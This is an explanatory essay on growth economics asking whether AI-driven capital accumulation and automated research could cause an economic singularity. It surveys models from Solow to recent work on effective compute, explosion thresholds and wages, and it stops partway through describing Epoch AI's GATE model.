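# Could AI and capital accumulation feed each other into an economic singularity?

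## How economies grow, and what an economic singularity would be

An economic singularity is a hypothetical period in which growth keeps accelerating until, within years or decades, output exceeds anything present economic models can describe. Much of the current interest in the idea comes from artificial intelligence. If machines could do people's work, an economy could spend part of its output on more machines, which would produce more output to spend on still more machines. This is the capital loop. Some of the output could also pay for research. If that research improves technology, and better technology leads to more or better research, there is also a research loop.

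Economists can use the theory of economic growth to study whether either loop would lead to runaway growth. For most of the theory's history, though, they have tried to explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady.

### More machines, same workers

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Robert Solow built in the 1950s. Output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, vehicles), labour L, and technology A, meaning the know-how that determines how much a given stock of machines and workers can produce:

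Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Economists estimate A as the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain, and call it total factor productivity, or TFP. In a competitive economy, the exponent α equals the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital. This share is roughly one third.

If α is exactly one third, and technology and the workforce are both held at 1, one machine yields one unit of output. Two units require 8 machines, three require 27, and four require 64. Each new machine adds less output than the one before because the same workforce is spread across more machines.

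Machines also wear out. Suppose people save a fifth of output and turn it into machines, while 5 percent of the existing stock breaks down each year. With one machine, the economy builds 0.2 machines a year and loses 0.05, so the stock grows. With 8 machines, it builds 0.4 and loses 0.4, so growth stops. If people saved twice as much, output would still level off, but at about 2.8 units instead of 2. In Solow's model, then, the capital loop exists but weakens until growth stops, because people are scarce and output can't be used to make more of them.

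Only improvements in technology, A, keep such an economy growing. If technology improves by about 1.3 percent a year, output per worker rises by 2 percent a year indefinitely, because better technology also lets the economy build more machines. Solow did not explain why technology improves. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of growth models and ten thousand years of data, observes that this choice in effect built steady growth into the model. Labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model, and those rates limit how fast everything else can grow.

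### Substitutes, complements and tasks

How much a fixed workforce limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Ticket machines and attendants in a car park have an elasticity above 1, because the owner replaces most of the attendants when machines get cheap, and a car park with enough machines hardly needs anyone. Lorries and drivers have an elasticity below 1, as long as lorries need drivers. A haulier with ten drivers and fifty lorries delivers little more than one with ten of each.

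When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarcer input limits output no matter how abundant the other becomes. The table shows this for one unit of labour, with machines and labour given equal weight.

| Machines | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output never reaches 2, even with a billion machines. At an elasticity of 2, each extra machine adds at least a quarter of a unit, so an economy that saves enough can grow through machines alone.

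For the economy as a whole, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, puts today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than 1. Its central question is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. In the extreme case of perfect substitution, output is what the machines make plus what the workers make, and the productivity of capital can be read as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The economist William Nordhaus also used elasticities above 1 to model a growth singularity.

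The task view of production explains how a technology can change the elasticity. On this view, making anything involves many tasks, some performed by people and the rest by machines. A bakery, for example, has to mix, knead, bake, deliver and sell. Automation moves a task from a worker to a machine, and the fraction of tasks that machines perform is the automation share. A machine can completely replace a baker at kneading, but it is much harder to substitute one task for another, because more kneading does not get the bread delivered.

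In the simplest version, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, the share of tasks automated replaces α in Solow's equation. Doubling output then takes eight times as many machines if a third of tasks are automated, four times as many if half are, and about 2.2 times as many if nine tenths are. If every task is automated, doubling the machines doubles output, so diminishing returns disappear. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, the tasks that people still perform limit output more.

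### Where technology comes from

From the 1980s on, economists included the production of technology in their growth models. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a machine. For example, two bakers can use the same recipe but cannot both use the same oven at full capacity. So an economy that doubles its machines and workers doubles its output, and if it also improves its ideas, output more than doubles.

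The standard equation for research, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, appears in this form, apart from the letter R, in Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount of technology the economy adds per year. R is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how past ideas affect new ones. When β is above zero, researchers make the easy discoveries first, and each further percentage point of improvement takes more effort than the last.

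When λ and β both equal 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to technology each year. Technology rises from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 over equal periods, so its growth rate falls from 100 percent to 50 to 33. To keep the growth rate steady, the number of researchers has to double whenever technology doubles. More generally, technology's steady growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. This ratio is the returns to research, and a low value means that ideas quickly become harder to find.

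Jones (2022) concludes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that the long-run growth of whole economies depends on how fast research effort grows. A large but constant number of scientists is not enough to sustain growth, so the research loop needs something that keeps adding researchers. In models of automated research, the outcome depends on whether better technology can add them faster than ideas get harder to find.

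### Three growth paths

The word "singularity" covers quite different paths. The familiar path is exponential growth, in which the yearly rate stays the same. Jones (2023), in slides also titled *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, fits a line of 2.0 percent a year to American output per person since 1880. At that rate, output per person doubles about every 35 years.

In accelerating growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising, but output stays finite at every date. If growth were 2 percent now and rose steadily by one percentage point per decade, output after a century would be about 1,100 times its present size.

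A finite-time singularity is a path on which output does reach infinity at a definite date. The simplest equation that produces one is

dy/dt = a·y^(1+e)

where y is output and a is a constant. Divide by y and the growth rate turns out to be a·y^e. If e is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If e is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Adding up the time that each further increase in output takes, all the way to infinity, gives a finite total:

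time left = 1 / (e × current growth rate)

With e = 0.5, an economy now growing at 2 percent a year reaches the singularity in 100 years, and one growing at 10 percent reaches it in 20. The time is finite because each doubling of output takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. In the 2 percent case, the doublings take 29 years, then 21, 15, 10 and so on, which add up to 100.

Such a path looks unremarkable for a long time. After 20 years of the hundred, the growth rate has risen from 2 to 2.5 percent, and output is only about 5 percent higher than it would have been under steady growth. After 50 years, output has quadrupled and is growing at 4 percent. It is 25 times its starting level after 80 years and 10,000 times after 99.

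No one expects infinite output, and the infinity partly reflects the choice of equation. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, works through this mathematics for AI systems that improve their successors. He shows that some equations produce growth faster than any exponential without a singularity, and that a feedback loop cannot produce a singularity if each cycle takes a fixed time.

In an example of Roodman's, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to raise every input to 2. Twice the labour, capital and skills, used with technology twice as good, makes 4 units of output. In the next generation reinvestment is four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. A generation later, output is 1,764. If technology stood still, output would only double each generation.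 Growth accelerates rapidly in this example, but output is still finite after any number of generations. Factories take time to build and inventions take time to spread, so unless those delays shrink towards zero, a real economy gets accelerating growth at most.

Ord and Roodman both read a singularity in a model as a sign that the model stops applying before the predicted date, because some limit it left out begins to matter. The economy could still grow a great deal before then. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses a finite threshold instead, growth of world output above 30 percent a year, which would double the economy in under three years.

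### The population loop

Steady growth is recent. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, counting from the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years and the next 600, then 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling time reached its 15-year low in 1975, and doublings since have taken 20 years or more.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) proposed a mechanism for the long acceleration. He assumed that technology limited population for most of history. When a better plough raised income per person above a certain level, more people survived, and the population grew until income per person fell back. He also assumed that a larger population made technology improve faster, because each person had some small chance of inventing something that everyone could then use. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate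 proportional to its size, which is the equation above with e = 1.

Population growth can still accelerate when ideas get harder to find, as long as extra output keeps turning into extra people. Suppose each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The acceleration would be slower, but on Kremer's figures the population growth rate would still rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population size.

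His data fit surprisingly well. Population grew by about 0.0003 percent a year a million years ago, by 0.06 percent around the year 1, by 0.6 percent around 1800 and by 2 percent in the 1960s. Across his 37 periods, population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found faster technological change in those that began with more land and so more people. A general tendency for everything to speed up over time could not explain that difference between societies.

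Roodman repeated the exercise with world output since 10,000 BCE and allowed for random shocks such as plagues. In his fitted model, output goes to infinity around 2047, give or take 16 years. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's sceptical essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, he puts the exponent e at about 0.55 and points out that any value above zero eventually produces a singularity.

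The date deserves little weight. By the formula for the time left, a singularity 28 years after 2019 with e = 0.55 would need growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019 (roughly, since the formula ignores the shocks). But world output had doubled since 2000, an average of about 3.7 percent a year. Roodman reports that growth since 1990 has been slower than his model predicts from earlier history.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead reads the same record as a few long stretches of steady growth with jumps between them. In his preferred version, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and industry is heading for a doubling time of about 6 years. He calculated that after another jump of similar size, output might double every couple of weeks. This extrapolates from two or three jumps, so it shows at most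 that another jump to faster growth would have precedents.

The figures are not reliable enough to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps, because estimates for the distant past rest on archaeology and a good deal of guesswork. Garfinkel doubts that a model with one variable could capture so varied a history, and Roodman concedes that the accelerations may have come in episodes, since the industrial revolution was larger than his smooth model predicts. For questions about AI, though, it matters more why growth stopped accelerating than whether it had accelerated smoothly.

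In Kremer's model, population cannot grow arbitrarily fast, so once technology improved quickly enough, population growth could not keep up and income per head began to rise. Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, because higher wages increase the earnings parents give up to care for children, education lengthens, and women's earnings rise relative to men's. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since halved. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had extended the earlier trend of accelerating population growth, apparently as a joke, to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026.

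So extra output stopped producing extra people, but more people still produced more ideas. Tom Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, notes that the research equation accounts for growth both before and after this change. When extra output produces extra people, the equation allows growth to accelerate. Without that feedback, it gives roughly constant growth as long as population keeps growing, so it is no surprise that growth has not accelerated since 1880.

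Machines do multiply with income, because a richer economy can buy more of them, and they can start working without the twenty years a person needs to grow up. In the loop Kremer described, the same population worked the fields and came up with the ideas. If machines took over only the work, they would close the capital loop, but the pace of invention would still depend on people. To restore the whole loop, machines would have to do the inventing too.

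## The view that replacing workers with machines would speed up growth by itself

Replacing workers with machines could change how fast an economy grows even if people still did all the inventing. In Solow's model, growth from adding machines alone fades because workers are scarce. If machines could do every task in production, including building and repairing other machines, a new machine would not require a worker.

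Output is then proportional to capital, and the growth rate follows from bookkeeping:

growth rate = (investment rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation rate

Suppose an economy's yearly output equals one third of its capital, and it loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. With 300 units of capital, it produces 100 units of output and loses 15 units of capital. If it invests 25 percent of output, it adds 25 units, so capital grows by 10 units, or about 3 percent. Output and investment grow at the same rate, so growth doesn't fade. If the economy invests 60 percent instead, capital grows by 45 units, or 15 percent, and the economy doubles about every five years. Higher saving now raises growth permanently, which it couldn't do in Solow's economy.

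So full automation removes the ceiling on growth through machines, but growth of 3 percent is no faster than the world economy has managed since 2000. Much faster growth requires people to invest more of their income, or machines that produce more each year relative to their cost. If a year's output equalled the whole capital stock, investing 25 percent would give growth of 20 percent. Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth unless people save almost nothing or machines reproduce very slowly. Today's ratio of output to capital is an uncertain guide to how fast machines could reproduce. It may understate the speed because much of today's capital is houses and roads, which yield little each year relative to their cost, but it could also overstate it because today's output includes what workers contribute.

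### Machines that keep improving

Now suppose machines improve at a steady 2 percent a year, with no speed-up in research, and investment stays at 25 percent of output. Growth starts at about 5 percent a year, 2 points of which come directly from the improvement. It reaches 14 percent after 35 years, 30 percent after 70 and 64 percent after 105.

Growth accelerates here without reaching a singularity in finite time, because machine productivity doubles every 35 years regardless of the economy's size. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second. If the pattern continues, one robot becomes 2, then 6, then 24. This eventually outpaces growth at any fixed rate, but the number of robots never reaches infinity.

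Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, showed that growth can accelerate in this way even if machines never replace workers completely. His model has a fixed workforce and one kind of capital, information capital, which improves quickly. He groups all other inputs with labour. Output growth is then a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs, where capital grows through improvements in what it can do as well as increases in its quantity. In a competitive economy, the weights are the two inputs' shares of income.

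If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 percent as machines become plentiful. The fixed workforce matters less and less, until output is almost proportional to capital and growth accelerates as in the example above. If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero and the workforce limits output.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25 and machines improve by 10 percent a year. Growth doesn't change dramatically for decades, but after about 70 years it exceeds the range of his chart. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the paper, points out that growth accelerates in the simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes.

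The delay occurs because, with an elasticity of 1.25, effective capital per worker has to grow about 33,000-fold to raise capital's share of income from one third to 80 percent. With an elasticity of 2, a 64-fold increase is enough. Small differences in the elasticity therefore move the take-off by decades, and estimates for the whole economy are too close to 1 to settle the matter. Nordhaus, who counts growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity, concluded from six tests on American data that one was not near.

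He also considered substitution by consumers. If they moved nearly all their spending to goods whose prices fall quickly, total consumption would grow as fast as the output of those goods, but no faster. Growth would accelerate only if people could use a product to make more of the same product.

### When robots become worth building

Nordhaus assumes the high elasticity. Hanson's 2001 growth model of machine intelligence suggests how an economy might arrive at it. Trammell and Korinek built their own model on this idea and on later work by Sasaki. In their model, capital consists of equipment, which makes workers more productive, and robots, which do exactly what workers do.

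A robot always costs the same amount of output. At first wages are too low for robots to be worth buying, so firms buy only equipment, and ordinary technical progress raises wages as it has for two centuries. Eventually a worker costs more than a robot. Firms then build both robots and equipment, the shortage of labour ends, and output becomes proportional to capital. As long as machines that can do all work are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, even if they never get cheaper.

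Rising wages may take a long time to make robots worth building. If wages rise by 2 percent a year, a robot that now costs ten times as much as the worker it replaces becomes worth building after about 116 years. The argument gives a reason to expect full automation eventually, but not to expect it soon unless robots also get cheaper.

Trammell and Korinek, following Hanson, also add land, whose supply is fixed. In their example, land earns 5 percent of all income. Growth then stops accelerating and settles at the rate of technical progress divided by land's share. If technical progress is 1 percent a year, growth is 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in an economy where a fixed workforce is the limit and capital earns a third of income. This result assumes that land's share stays at 5 percent as other inputs grow. If other inputs were harder to substitute for land than this assumes,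 land's share would rise and output would eventually hit a ceiling.

### Wages during the transition

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy moving toward full automation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and machines take over the least demanding first. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks that only people can do limit output.

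Workers whose tasks are automated move into the tasks that remain. If automation advances far enough relative to the capital stock, there are more workers than those tasks need, and the surplus has to do jobs that machines can also do. From then on, a worker earns only what it would cost to use a machine instead. This can happen well before machines can do everything. With the 4.6 units of capital per worker that the simulations start from, it happens when machines can do 82 percent of tasks. With 9 units per worker, it would take 90 percent, so capital accumulation protects wages unless automation advances too quickly.

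Their four scenarios differ only in how quickly machines take over the tasks.

| Scenario | Automation | Output and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2 percent a year and wages rise with it |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth settles at 18 percent |
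| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years and growth takes off earlier |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left to people | Wages collapse, then recover from about year 9 as capital catches up |

With their parameters, the collapse leaves wages at a little over a third of their starting level. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which presents the scenarios to a policy audience, adds that wages may fall in this way even if full automation never happens.

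The 18 percent growth depends on how much households invest as well as on how much the machines produce. A machine produces half its own value each year, and households respond to such high returns by investing 56 percent of output. This adds 28 percent to the stock of machines each year, or 18 percent after subtracting the 10 percent that wear out. At the start of the simulations, replacing worn-out machines takes about 21.5 percent of output. If households kept investing only that share after full automation, the economy would grow by less than 1 percent a year, more slowly than under business as usual.

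Scarce materials make the results worse. When Korinek and Suh reran the business-as-usual scenario with a mineral that nobody can produce and that earns a tenth of income, wages peaked after about 10 years and growth eventually stopped. Land had no such effect in Trammell and Korinek's example because technology kept improving there, whereas total factor productivity is constant in this scenario.

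Workers fare very differently in Nordhaus's simulation, where wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, although capital takes nearly all income. The outcomes differ because Nordhaus's machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people. Each additional machine makes a worker slightly more useful, and these gains add up as the number of machines grows. In Korinek and Suh's economy, an extra worker ends up adding exactly as much as an extra machine. Trammell and Korinek show that wages can also fall when better robots attract investment away from the equipment that makes workers productive.

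### An economy that runs on compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar end state without assuming any particular elasticity, though people may keep some work permanently. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any given kind of work and that compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy and machinery along with the compute.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and moving goods. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the economy grows, and its price stays bounded. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and customer support as examples.

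Suppose people kept one bottleneck task to themselves. Their output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, so the price of their work would climb until compute became the cheaper way to do more of it. Compute therefore ends up doing at least part of every bottleneck task. People may go on working at the same tasks, but each hour they put in is now worth the compute it saves. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

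output = output per unit of compute × (compute + the compute that would replace the workers)

Supplementary work adds a further, limited amount. Compute was useful only in combination with people before AGI, but afterwards their contributions add together, and output grows at the same rate as compute.

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose replacing a nurse takes compute that could otherwise produce £40,000 worth of goods a year. A hospital won't pay a nurse more than that, and competition between employers keeps the wage from falling below it. If the economy grows a hundredfold, the nurse still earns £40,000. People in supplementary work that machines never take over earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise somebody would replace them.

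As a result, labour's share of income goes to zero while wages stay above zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, that all computers together manage about 10^21, and that the distant limit might be 10^54. At that limit, human work would be a negligible part of the total. By the same figures, though, eight billion brains still have tens of thousands to millions of times the capacity of today's computers. Compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them.

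He also argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than in a world without AI. A group of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. In an efficient economy, moving them there can't raise total output, so they must already earn at least that much outside it. Workers in some occupations can still lose. Wages adjust gradually if compute is scarce during the transition, but if it is plentiful and a new algorithm suddenly automates an occupation's last task, wages in that occupation drop at once.

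Restrepo finds no growth explosion, even when compute also does scientific work, but he takes the growth of compute as given. His model includes the effect of compute on output but not the use of output to buy more compute. If people spent a fixed fraction of output on compute at a constant price, the investment equation from the start would apply again, and growth would be steady. If compute also kept getting cheaper, growth would accelerate.

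Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, object most to this gap. They doubt that compute will keep expanding as it has, because annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent around the turn of the century to 4 percent in 2015–2018. People may also remain cheaper for a long time at jobs that machines can technically do. They cite an estimate that people would stay cheaper at many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. Their evidence on chips is mixed, because they also report that hardware for language models became 45 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, or about 50 percent a year.

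Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's assumptions that doubling compute and labour doubles output, and that people value the extra output in proportion. Shortages of rare earths or other materials could keep output from doubling. The assumption about value fails if people have enough of some goods or want others only because their neighbours lack them. Thompson and colleagues also doubt Restrepo's reassurance about wages, which rests on comparing full automation with none at all. People who work in today's partly automated economy could still lose from the move to full automation, particularly if machines take over the most expert parts of their jobs. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

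One of their points strengthens the case for the capital loop. No amount of compute can replace an athlete, because spectators want to watch people compete, but the economy can keep growing with a fixed supply of athletes. Machines only have to do enough tasks to let output expand indefinitely, which is a weaker requirement than Restrepo's.

### When production itself improves the machines

In all these models, machines improve at a rate fixed in advance, if they improve at all. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, make the improvement depend on production. Performing a task generates data about it, and AI trained on that data makes capital more productive at the task. Each additional piece of data helps less than the last. But data accumulates and never wears out, and the more productive capital becomes, the more tasks it takes over.

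If the number of machines is fixed, this process is slow, and growth fades away. If machines accumulate without new data, growth is at best steady. If machines and data accumulate together, output reaches infinity at a definite date. A larger economy generates more data, which makes each machine more productive, and the extra output is invested in more machines, which generate still more data. The result holds even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because machines eventually take over nearly all of them.

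Output per unit of capital now rises with the size of the economy rather than with time, as in Nordhaus's model. If it rises with the fourth root of output, for example, each unit of capital produces twice as much in an economy 16 times as large. Ignoring depreciation, this is the singularity equation with an exponent e of 0.25. An economy that starts out growing at 5 percent a year would reach infinite output in 80 years.

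The argument depends on the assumption that more data can raise productivity without limit. The support for this assumption comes from language models, whose errors fall by a predictable fraction each time the training data grows by a given multiple. Farboodi and colleagues then treat productivity as the inverse of the error, perhaps raised to some power, and acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption. In the simplest case, cutting errors from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise output per machine tenfold. That can't be right for many jobs, since a self-driving lorry, for example, would still carry one load at a time even if it stopped making mistakes.

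One defense of assuming unlimited productivity is that capital accumulation would make automation cheap anyway. That may be a good reason to expect machines to take over the tasks, but it doesn't produce a singularity. If there is a limit to how productive data can make a machine, the investment equation applies again, and the economy grows at a steady rate that depends on how much people invest and how quickly machines pay for themselves.

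## The view that automated research would make growth explode

Research could keep making machines more productive after data from production had stopped doing so. If machines also did the research, better technology would increase output, which could fund more machines, and those machines would do more research. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of this loop in the mid-1960s. He wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

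Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) worked out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* when such a loop would speed up and when it would fade. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains the simplest case, in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on how capable it already is. Growth fades towards zero if returns are decreasing, but if they are increasing, capability becomes infinite within a finite time (a finite-time singularity).

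### Machines as researchers

Take the research equation, dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β), and set λ to 1. If machines do all the research, capital K replaces the number of researchers R. Dividing by A gives

growth rate of technology = δ × K × A^(−β)

Better technology lowers this growth rate because ideas become harder to find, but raises it because the economy can afford more machines. If the number of machines rises in proportion to technology, the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). With β at 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time technology improves fourfold, and the economy heads for a finite-time singularity. With β at 1, growth is steady. With β at 2, the growth rate halves whenever technology doubles.

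The number of machines rises faster than technology. In Solow's economy with a capital share of one third, doubling technology eventually multiplies output by about 2.8, counting the extra machines that the higher output funds. Growth therefore accelerates whenever β is below 1.5. By itself, the capital loop would fade in this economy, but it still helps the research loop outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

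Aghion and colleagues also showed that a singularity doesn't require machines to do all the research. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, output reaches infinity in finite time if

(automation share of research × returns to research) / (1 − α) > 1

where α is the exponent on capital in production. If α is one third and the returns to research are 1, machines have to do more than two thirds of the research. If machines also take over half of the tasks that people now do in production, α rises to two thirds, and anything above a third of the research is enough.

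If machines take over production but not research, and improve at a steady pace, growth accelerates without a singularity. Trammell and Korinek, following Aghion and colleagues, call this a Type I growth explosion and call a finite-time singularity Type II.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth argued that machines able to do what people do would restore the feedback loop that once ran through population growth. He found that many growth models lead to explosive growth once capital can replace labour in both production and research.

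Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argued that an economy could make full use of the increasing returns from ideas once it could double its AI workforce by building more computers. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

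### The explosion condition

Aghion and colleagues treat research as one activity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides it into fields that speed one another up. Software research lets AI systems do the same work with less computing power. Hardware research provides more computing power for the same money. All other research improves technology across the economy, which makes the economy richer and able to buy more computers.

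Effective compute, the amount of computing after adjusting for better software, links these fields. If a new program does the same job with half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new hardware. It can also grow because the economy buys more hardware or because each pound buys better hardware. With automation, effective compute does some of the work in research and production, so an increase in it can lead to further increases.

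Growth explodes, in their model, if

fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA / (1 − α) > 1

Each f is an automation share: fY for the production of goods and services, fS for software research, fH for hardware research and fA for all other research. Each r is the returns to research in the corresponding field. Capital's share of income is α, and labour's is 1 − α.

To see how the condition works, suppose machines do 10 percent of the tasks in hardware research, so fH is 0.1. A 1 percent increase in effective compute then adds 0.1 percent to the research effort. If the returns to hardware research are 5, hardware eventually becomes 0.5 percent better, which raises effective compute by a further 0.5 percent. The software term works in the same way.

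The production term, fY, represents the capital loop. If machines do 10 percent of the work that people used to do in production, the same 1 percent increase eventually raises output by 0.1 percent, which pays for 0.1 percent more hardware. The last term represents general research. Better technology raises output directly, and some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again. Dividing by 1 − α adds up these later rounds.

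If the four terms add up to more than 1, each increase in effective compute leads to a larger increase. If machines do none of the work, all four terms are zero, and faster computers add neither workers nor researchers.

Davidson and colleagues put rS at about 1, rH at 5, rA at 0.32 and labour's share at 0.6. The hardware figure is high because chips' computing power has grown much faster than investment in them. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview by a careers charity, reports that semiconductor investment rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is about 4 doublings of investment for 20 doublings of computing power, or a ratio close to 5.

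The table shows what each kind of automation contributes with these values.

| Where machines take over tasks | Contribution if they do everything | Automation share that causes an explosion by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | None; full automation gives steady growth |
| Software research | About 1 | About 100 percent |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20 percent |
| Other research | 0.53 | None; full automation isn't enough |
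| All four equally | 7.53 | About 13 percent |

With 10 percent automation everywhere, the sum is 0.75. An extra 1 percent of effective compute leads to another 0.75 percent, then 0.57 percent, and so on, for a total of about 4 percent. Automation speeds up growth but doesn't make it explode. With 15 percent automation, the sum is 1.13, so each round is larger than the last and the total has no limit.

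A threshold of 13 percent is far below the full automation that many models of production require for runaway growth. In a model without bottlenecks, an economy reaches it when firms and laboratories spend £13 on compute for every £87 they spend on people. But two thirds of the sum comes from hardware research. If the returns to hardware research were 2 instead of 5, the threshold would be about 22 percent.

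The low figure for other research supports Trammell and Korinek's point that automating research might not transform growth unless machines also take over production. Even if machines did all research outside computing, the sum in the condition would be only 0.53. Ideas in the wider economy get harder to find so quickly that adding researchers isn't enough to make up for it.

Software research is on the borderline. 80,000 Hours reduces the question to whether doubling the effort that goes into AI algorithms, with the number of chips unchanged, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms, which would mean rS is at least 1. It cites Davidson's March 2025 estimate of how far such a loop would go before it ran into limits. He thought it would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, but that ten was possible.

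Growth can explode at lower returns to software research if software and the rest of the economy feed back into each other. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in each other sector, and output reaches infinity within six years. Full automation of software brings the sum to about 1, and the 5 percent elsewhere adds 0.33, mostly from hardware. If returns to software research were 0.6, the sum would be 0.93, which is too low for growth to explode.

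### How fast the remaining tasks have to go

Davidson and colleagues concede that the investment rates in their simulations are implausibly high. This weakens the six-year date more than the threshold. The threshold is the same whatever fixed fraction of output is invested, because investment then grows along with output. With a lower fraction, the loop would take longer to speed up.

Their estimates of research returns also come from chess engines and computer vision, where progress is easy to measure. Research on the AI systems that would do the automating could have higher or lower returns. Full automation of software puts the sum so close to 1 that a modest error in these estimates could change whether growth is predicted to explode in that scenario.

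The baseline's most important simplification is that it has no bottlenecks. More work on some tasks can always make up for a shortage of work on others. Suppose machines do 15 percent of a laboratory's tasks, and their work on those tasks increases a millionfold. In the baseline, the laboratory completes about eight times as much research, even though the same people still do the other 85 percent. That's hard to believe if, for instance, the machines write the code and people have to run the physical experiments.

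If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, the machines would help much less. However much work they did, the laboratory could complete at most about 1.4 times as much research as its people could alone, even if everyone whose task was automated moved to the remaining tasks. Aghion and colleagues similarly concluded from their own model that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

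Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples the laboratory's maximum output, because twice as many people work on each remaining task and the automated tasks no longer limit output. An automation share that keeps rising can therefore have the same effect as a fixed share in the baseline.

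With the returns above, an elasticity of 0.5 and equal automation everywhere, the explosion condition is met when each doubling of effective compute automates at least 4.5 percent of the tasks that people still do. Growth then accelerates. With less automation, each increase in effective compute leads to a smaller one and the loop fades.

Machines have to take over only 4.5 percent of the remaining tasks with each doubling, but they have to keep doing so without end. After 100 doublings, people would have to be doing only 1 percent of the tasks they started with. Because growth is accelerating, each doubling takes less time than the last, so machines have to take over a growing share of the remaining tasks each year. The last tasks may include the hardest to automate.

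The reply fails if machines can never do some essential tasks. If 10 percent of tasks stay with people permanently, people and machines together can do at most 100 times what people could do alone. If half of the tasks stay with people, the limit is 4 times. Near the limit, additional compute adds almost nothing to research or production, and long-run growth again depends on the number of people. An economy could still grow enormously as it approached the hundredfold limit, but it wouldn't have a singularity.

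### When investment responds to automation

Even if the explosion condition holds, people might not want to invest enough to make the loop run fast. *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, includes this investment decision. It comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. In the model, a planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on hardware and software. The planner chooses the division that gives a representative household the most valuable stream of consumption, with future consumption discounted.

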